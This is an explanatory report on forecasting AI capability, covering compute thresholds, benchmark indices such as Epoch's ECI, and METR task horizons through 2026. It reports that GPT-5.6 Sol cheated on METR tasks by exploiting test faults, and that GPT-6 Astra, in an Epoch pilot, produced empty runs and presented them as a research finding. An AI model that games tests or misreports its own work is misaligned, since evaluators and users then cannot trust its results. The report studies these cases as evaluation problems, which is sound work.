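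In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The usual count of training compute includes the student's training but not the teacher's. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest allowing for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in ways like this. Because distillation needs a strong teacher, it does more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones. It therefore matters most for dangers that grow with the number of people who can access a capable model.

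Developers also train models on *synthetic data*, which is text written by other models. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after training on such data, using about 2% more compute. Previously, a model needed about 34 billion parameters to do well on that test.

Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pre-training. Whether to count that compute is a matter of convention. The EU's AI Act counts it, but Erben and colleagues would leave out compute spent on any data that a developer could reuse for other models. Two careful analysts can therefore report different totals for the same model.

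### Compute spent after training

A trained model can also perform better if it uses more compute on each task. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference compute could therefore match between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training compute. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 1,000 times more compute, or 10²⁷ FLOP.

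Pistillo and Villalobos are less optimistic about large trades between training and inference compute. Increasing inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 usually reduces training compute by about a factor of 100. In mathematics and coding, training compute can be reduced by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but this takes 100,000 to a million times more inference compute. Ord's exchange rate comes from earlier work by Villalobos and a colleague, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

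The gains also tend to level off, after which more inference compute doesn't help until engineers improve the method. Even so, Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model. The compute available for inference is also growing quickly. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

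Training compute is a less reliable warning of AI-assisted biological weapons than of large-scale job replacement. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need good answers to only a few hard questions and could spend heavily on running the model for each, so a model with modest training compute might be enough. Replacing a large part of a country's workforce means running models on billions of tasks, and multiplying the cost of each by 10,000 would make that too expensive.

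Tools add capability without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software, and Epoch AI shows o3 scoring well above its usual level when it has tools. A forecaster could in principle estimate the value of reasoning training or distillation and add it to the compute figure. Tools are harder to allow for, because a user may connect new ones long after the model's release.

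Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument that capability depends on much more than compute, and that risk also depends on many other factors, including the training data and where people use the model. Its examples include Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperforms the far larger Falcon 180B.

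That comparison is stronger evidence against using parameter count than against using compute. Llama-3 8B has about 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon 180B, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the formula, its training took about five times less compute. At Ho's best guess, algorithmic progress would save roughly that much in half a year to a year. Hooker's other point, that risk does not follow from capability alone, applies equally to benchmarks and task horizons.

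### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had trained each new generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Following the old trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

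Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning training, with which a developer could reach the same performance using roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments. Under pressure from competitors, it instead trained a smaller model as well as it could.

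Pre-training still improved models in 2025, though reasoning training improved them more per dollar. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of different sizes within about eight months in 2024, so algorithms changed little between them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post in tmychow's newsletter, used these models to work out how much benchmark scores should rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did as well as or better than the Llama trend predicted.

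Developers can scale up reasoning training without using much more total compute only while it is a small share of the total. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI expected the industry to reach that limit within about a year. Further increases would then require nearly as much extra compute as scaling up the whole training process. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 was a temporary break in the growth of training compute, and a forecaster fitting a line through both periods would need to allow for a one-off jump in the capability gained per FLOP.

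### Whether the largest runs still mark the frontier

Defenders of compute accept most of these objections but argue that the most capable models should still be among those with the most training compute, because companies can use the same tricks on large models as on small ones. Ord and Epoch AI both give this as a reason to keep compute as a filter. Erben and colleagues would use it only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

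In 2025 the evidence that training compute predicts capability was mixed. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year, yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly outperform its rivals. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, and GPT-5 matched its performance a month later.

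The models of 2026 should provide a better test, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the training compute of their leading models, so nobody outside the companies can rank them by it. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November. The best clue to training compute is Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. If that holds for Fable 5.2, the top-ranked model used far less training compute than Grok 4 did a year earlier, and the claim fails at the top of the ranking. The claim may still be true if Fable 5.2 is one of the exceptions.

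A company's total compute seems to fit the evidence better than the compute in any single run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship model took less compute to train. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals include experiments, synthetic data and teacher models, most of which are left out of the count for a single model. The totals also include the cost of serving customers, so they are better for judging which companies could build the next frontier model than how capable it will be.

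Erben and colleagues write that compute would be useless as an early warning if companies kept their existing base models and went on improving them with later training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, and Anthropic, which says it did not use very large training runs for most of its models, has reached the lead. The early stages of such a shift would look roughly like this from outside, although Anthropic has not revealed how often it trains a new base model.

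## Benchmark scores and capability indices

Training compute leaves out much of what reasoning training, better data and tools add to a model. A benchmark score reflects all three, but a single benchmark usually gives a usable trend for only a few years, and sometimes only months.

### The life of a single benchmark

Epoch AI's tests on the strategy video game Slay the Spire show how quickly a benchmark can saturate. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of them, so a better model could score at most two percentage points higher. At the hardest setting, Astra wins 17% of runs, but most of the other models win almost none, so their scores there can't be used to rank them.

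Most benchmarks go through the same stages. At first every model scores near zero, even if some are much better than others. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that both would get 0% on FrontierMath. Scores then climb steeply until they reach *saturation*, when the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them. A straight line fitted to the first stage predicts that scores will stay near zero. A line fitted to the steep middle soon projects scores above 100%, and one fitted near the top suggests that progress has stopped.

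By September 2026, scores on some of the hardest benchmarks were at or near the maximum. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (49 of the 50 problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a finding by Akhtar and colleagues that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often. Scores can also level off below 100% because a benchmark contains mistakes. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October and judged three of them flawed and one sound. It could not judge the other four because too little about them had been published.

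*Contamination*, when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, can raise scores without any gain in skill. Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data includes a lot about it. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers also ran the models on the game's sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the two win rates aren't directly comparable, but the models can't have relied only on training data about the original game.

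Contamination can distort a trend much more than a ranking. Zhu describes a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the order of the models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The contamination would therefore matter little to a customer choosing between two models, but it would make a three-year extrapolation of the index wrong by a factor of more than four.

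When a benchmark stops being useful, its makers replace it, which breaks the trend line unless someone runs the older models on the new test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, revised its index so that 60% of the tests are hidden (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*). Hidden questions are harder to leak or train on, but they are also harder for outsiders to check, so the revised ranking does better on one requirement of the checklist and worse on another.

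### How a scoring rule can create a jump

The shape of the curve also depends on how the benchmark awards points. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model completes each with probability *p*, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. If the benchmark gives credit for each step, the expected score is *p*. If it gives credit only for finishing the whole task, the expected score is p^10:

| Score with credit for each step (*p*) | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
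|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with credit only for the whole task (p^10) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount from each column to the next. Someone who sees only the bottom row would think it had barely changed for a long time and then improved suddenly.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute over *emergent abilities*. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them. One example was three-digit addition, which versions of GPT-3 almost always got wrong until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when accuracy rose sharply. If dangerous skills appeared this way, forecasters who extended a trend line would have no warning.

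Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Most of the reported cases were scored with rules that gave no partial credit, such as requiring an exactly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also tested the models on more questions and found that even the smaller ones got a few right.

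Schaeffer and colleagues' result means that a forecaster can often find a smoother quantity to extrapolate, but the harm itself may not grow smoothly. Someone trying to make a virus has to get every essential step right, so an all-or-nothing score reflects the danger better than one that gives partial credit.

It is therefore better to project *p* and then convert it to whole-task success. In the table, raising *p* from 80% to 90% raises whole-task success from 11% to 35%, while a straight line through the whole-task scores at 70% and 80% would predict only 19%. But in real tasks, a model may notice a mistake and try again, or make one early error that ruins everything after it, so the conversion has to come from data on whole tasks.

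### Building an index from many benchmarks

To get a trend that outlasts any one benchmark, Epoch AI uses *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The basic formula is:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

- *P* is the model's expected score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1.
- *θ* is the model's capability, which becomes its score on the index.
- *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
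- *a* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- *σ* is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). It turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and produces the S-shaped curve described above.

For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the formula predicts a score of 12% for a model at 140, 50% at 150, 88% at 160 and 98% at 170. A steeper slope would make the benchmark saturate sooner.

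The formula also shows how little a saturated benchmark contributes. A commenter on the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that item response theory has a measure of how precisely a test locates a test-taker at each level of ability. In this model the measure equals a² × P × (1 − P), which is largest when *P* is 50% and about a thirteenth as large when *P* is 98%.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated θ, *a* and *b* together from 1,324 scores, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares some with a third model.

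The data do not determine the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore had to choose two reference points for its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. If it had set GPT-5 at 170 instead, the same progress would appear twice as fast.

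The estimates are least reliable at the ends of the curve. Most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. At the other end, the logistic function never reaches 1, so a score of 100% would imply infinite capability, and the analyst has to substitute a slightly lower score. On the invented benchmark above, substituting 99% would put the model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% would put it 35 points above. The real index averages over many benchmarks, which reduces the effect, but Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters. It will matter more as more models get perfect scores.

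### Where the index stands

According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has gained 14 points a year in the era of reasoning models, but models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The best model without reasoning scored about 133 in September 2024, so a forecaster who extended the slower trend would have expected about 146 by November 2026.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon within three points. Extending the faster trend from GPT-5's score of 150 gives about 168 for November. Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 is nearly half a year ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's contribution to AI research as a possible reason for faster progress, but warn that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

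Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ran from about 159 to 166, which is as wide as half a year of progress. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this method gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Astra and Opus 5.5 have the same rounded score, but the new method gives a 72% chance that Astra is more capable.

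### What a point on the index is worth

In the formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^a. On the invented benchmark, any ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which raises the chance of success from 12% to 50% for a model that starts at 140, but only from 88% to 98% for one that starts at 160. Equal steps on the index therefore multiply the odds on a test by equal factors, but they have no fixed relation to amounts of useful work or danger.

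Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the units. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's task horizons and found that the scores rose linearly with the logarithm of task length. One year of progress at the frontier, 0.55 points on their original scale, corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long, so a linear trend on the index is an exponential trend in hours. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index, largely on private benchmarks, and uses the slope of its scores over time to judge whether its progress is accelerating.

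Danger can also rise suddenly when a model gains the last skill an attacker was missing, while further benchmark points add little. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, scored 160 in October on Epoch AI's separate version of the ECI for hacking. That was 11 points below Astra and Opus 5.5, but GLM 5.3 was still capable enough to break into six versions of Firefox.

### Scores against real work

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released in October 2025. In a later update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update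 to July, gives 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

| Model | ECI | Projects done to a professional standard (RLI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% |
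| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The index and the share of freelance projects finished rise together, but not at a fixed rate. Between Fable 5 and Astra, the index rose seven points and the share of projects finished rose about 5 percentage points. Between Astra and Fable 5.2, the index rose five points and the share rose about 20. The S-curve alone doesn't explain this, because the odds of success rose about 1.4-fold in the first interval and 2.6-fold in the second. Part of the difference may come from how the testers set up the agents, since the first three figures are from the Center for AI Safety and the last three from Anthropic's table. A forecaster who used the earlier rate to convert index points into freelance work would still have greatly underestimated Fable 5.2.

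Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would have, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

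All of that work needed changes before it could be used. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to replacing the staff. Kelly Hong tested six models again in November and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard for an employee, not even the two named in the title, which had the highest ECI scores.

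The models may still be improving despite these results. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that task. Diffuse social harm from job losses may develop in the same way. An employer gains little from a model that does most of a task but needs someone to find its mistakes. Once the model passes a certain level of quality, the employer can hand over the whole task, though the benchmark score may have risen steadily throughout.

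Reliability is part of that quality, and a single attempt at each question doesn't measure it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when an answer counted only if the model stayed right across repeated tries and close variants of the question. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. Most of the mistakes involved reading images. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show the level it reliably reaches.

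Whether a model's best result over many attempts or its reliability matters more to a forecaster depends on the danger. The best result matters more for hacking, because a hacker can run a model a hundred times and use the one attack that works. Job losses depend more on reliability, since a business that wants to replace an accountant needs the model to be right nearly every time.

### One capability or several

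An index with one number per model assumes that models differ mainly in a single general ability. Zhu tested this in August 2026 with *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The data came from Artificial Analysis and covered 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or involve using tools. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations that had a score on all of them. (A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting.)

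A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Both results support a one-number index, but release date alone explained about half of the main factor's variation. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though with so small a sample the drop could be due to chance.

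Correlations between benchmark scores can mislead anyone using a capability index to predict harm. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two skills that have improved since 2023 will look related, even if a company could improve one without the other. Comparing models released around the same time is a better test of whether models that are stronger in one skill also tend to be stronger in the other.

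The number of factors also depends on the method and the test-takers. Zhu cites one study that found three and another that found eight. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which adds people to the comparison, uses four. Most people score almost perfectly on visual and abstract puzzles but little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and many models do the reverse. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so a forecast of when models will reach "human level" on an index depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

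### Do the benchmarks only measure what companies train for?

Critics object that benchmark makers choose tasks that current models are close to solving and computers can easily mark. Developers train models on similar kinds of task. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that companies sometimes train for the benchmark itself. A rising index could then reflect progress on the tasks that companies find easiest to train for, while untested skills lag behind.

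Ho and colleagues found some evidence of this specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The remaining weaknesses may also be getting harder to test, because they are harder to describe and so harder to turn into questions with a marking scheme. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are harder to describe because simple errors and made-up facts are no longer the reason for them.

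Defenders reply that an index predicts results on benchmarks not used to calculate it. Zhu checked this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, though the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. If companies were only training their models to pass particular tests, success on one test would predict success on another much less accurately.

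The reply is effective against the charge that high scores mostly come from training for individual tests, but weaker against the charge that benchmarks as a group leave things out. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four would have been a stricter test. All 12 benchmarks also consist of tasks that someone could write down and score. In the 2025 virus trial, high scores on biology benchmarks did not translate into success for beginners in the lab, and agreement among the benchmarks could not have revealed that.

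## Task horizon

Epoch AI's index can rank two models, but a forecaster still has to work out what people could do with a model that scores 174. METR's task horizon expresses capability in hours of human work, which is easier to connect to a danger. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this link to an outside scale the key idea of the method. This link makes every result depend on how well METR timed the humans, and on whether the tasks that take people longest are also the hardest for models.

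### From a set of tasks to a number of hours

METR starts by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 of them. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about 8 hours. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. A computer scores every result.

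METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. The original paper used over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

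Next, METR gives the model tools and runs it on each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six today. Each run counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

- *P* is the chance that the model succeeds.
- *t* is the time human experts need for the task.
- *h* is the model's 50% horizon.
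- *β* is the slope, or how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length.
- *σ* is the logistic function, as in the formula for Epoch AI's index.

Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people took to complete it, and estimates only *h* and *β* from the model's results.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 (both invented). On a 10-hour task, log₂(10 ÷ 10) is 0, and σ(0) is 50%. Other lengths give:

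| Human time for the task | 3 minutes | 2 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 99% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which *P* is 80%. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is about 1.39, and 1.39 ÷ 0.6 is 2.31 doublings. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% ones.

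The two horizons also doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days at 80% reliability and every 207 days at 50%. A forecaster who requires 80% therefore gets the same curve with a delay. With the invented slope and a doubling every four months, the delay is about nine months.

Horizons at much higher reliability are harder to project. In the example, the 99% horizon would be only 3 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

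### What the number does not mean

The task horizon does not measure how long a model takes to complete a task. Models are faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If runs were independent, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. Running a model again on a task it has failed therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

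According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph usually imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects the inference that AI with an 8-hour horizon can automate jobs. Most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score, and the horizon for other kinds of work can differ greatly from the one for software.

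METR's timings also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed real repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched the predictions from the contractors' times, not the staff's. A 10-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee half an hour to two hours.

### The trend from 2025 to mid-2026

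Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the range by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs and refitting the trend. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a fixed date. But o3 was above the trend, which hints that growth had sped up.

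In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The number that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured 14 models again, and the older ones came out lower and most of the newer ones higher:

| Model | 50% horizon, first set of tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% range, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
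| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The new task set gives lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models, which makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two task sets measure slightly different things.

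On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. The error had affected its published horizons, including one for Claude Opus 4.6 published eleven days earlier. The corrected horizon for that model was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra, who works at METR. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. If horizons double every 131 days, they take about 16 months to grow that much.

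The range was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks. A curve can locate a model's 50% point only if there are enough tasks on both sides of it, and few tasks were longer than 12 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A month later, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before release but did not give a time horizon. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

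### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

Later in June, METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed for another reason. The model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. On METR's standard setup it did so more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs, as METR (2026) reported:

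| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The figures differ so much because the rules make different assumptions about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would not have solved the task honestly. Leaving those runs out avoids that assumption but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

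METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That was a reasonable way to decide whether the model was dangerous, but a forecaster can't use the model as evidence for the trend, because METR partly assumed the trend when assessing it. The same applies to Mythos 5.

A chart with one dot per model hides this problem. METR's usual rule would have put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, slightly below Opus 4.6, and a reader might have concluded that progress had stopped. METR also notes that the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so some of the variation between models could come from the test.

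### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurement in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal names GPT-6 Astra among the models that reached a horizon of a working week. The doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the two most recent rates in *Time Horizon 1.1*:

| Measurement | Models included | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
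|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 12-fold |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, with the first paper's figures for the oldest models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| *Time Horizon 1.1* | since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| *Time Horizon 1.1* | since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold |
| November 2026 update | recent models | about 110 days | 100-fold |

*Time Horizon 1.1* confirms that task horizons have grown faster since about 2023 than before, but it isn't evidence of a further acceleration in 2026. The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on where the fitted data begins. The update's three rates come from largely the same measurements, but extrapolating them over two years gives horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20.

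Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

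Models are improving at this kind of work too. A year ago, METR rated the best test designs by models "clearly below the bar". It now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though a design could presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR's own staff. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

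This weakness matters for the danger of a company losing control of its own AI research, because research includes deciding what is worth trying. Mythos 5 showed a similar weakness in June, when it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task. A forecaster who extends the software trend to a year-long research project assumes that judgment will improve along with the ability to write and repair code. METR does not yet have the data to test that assumption.

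### Are the tasks too clean?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, which real work often lacks. To investigate this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has also found that task horizons have grown exponentially in several fields outside software, from different starting levels.

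If METR is right that the horizon on real work differs from the measured one only in level, not in growth rate, forecasters can correct for the difference by adding a fixed delay. Suppose the horizon on real work is a tenth of the measured one. That is a gap of 3.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon on real work reaches any given length about a year after the measured one does. If it also grows more slowly, the delay keeps increasing.

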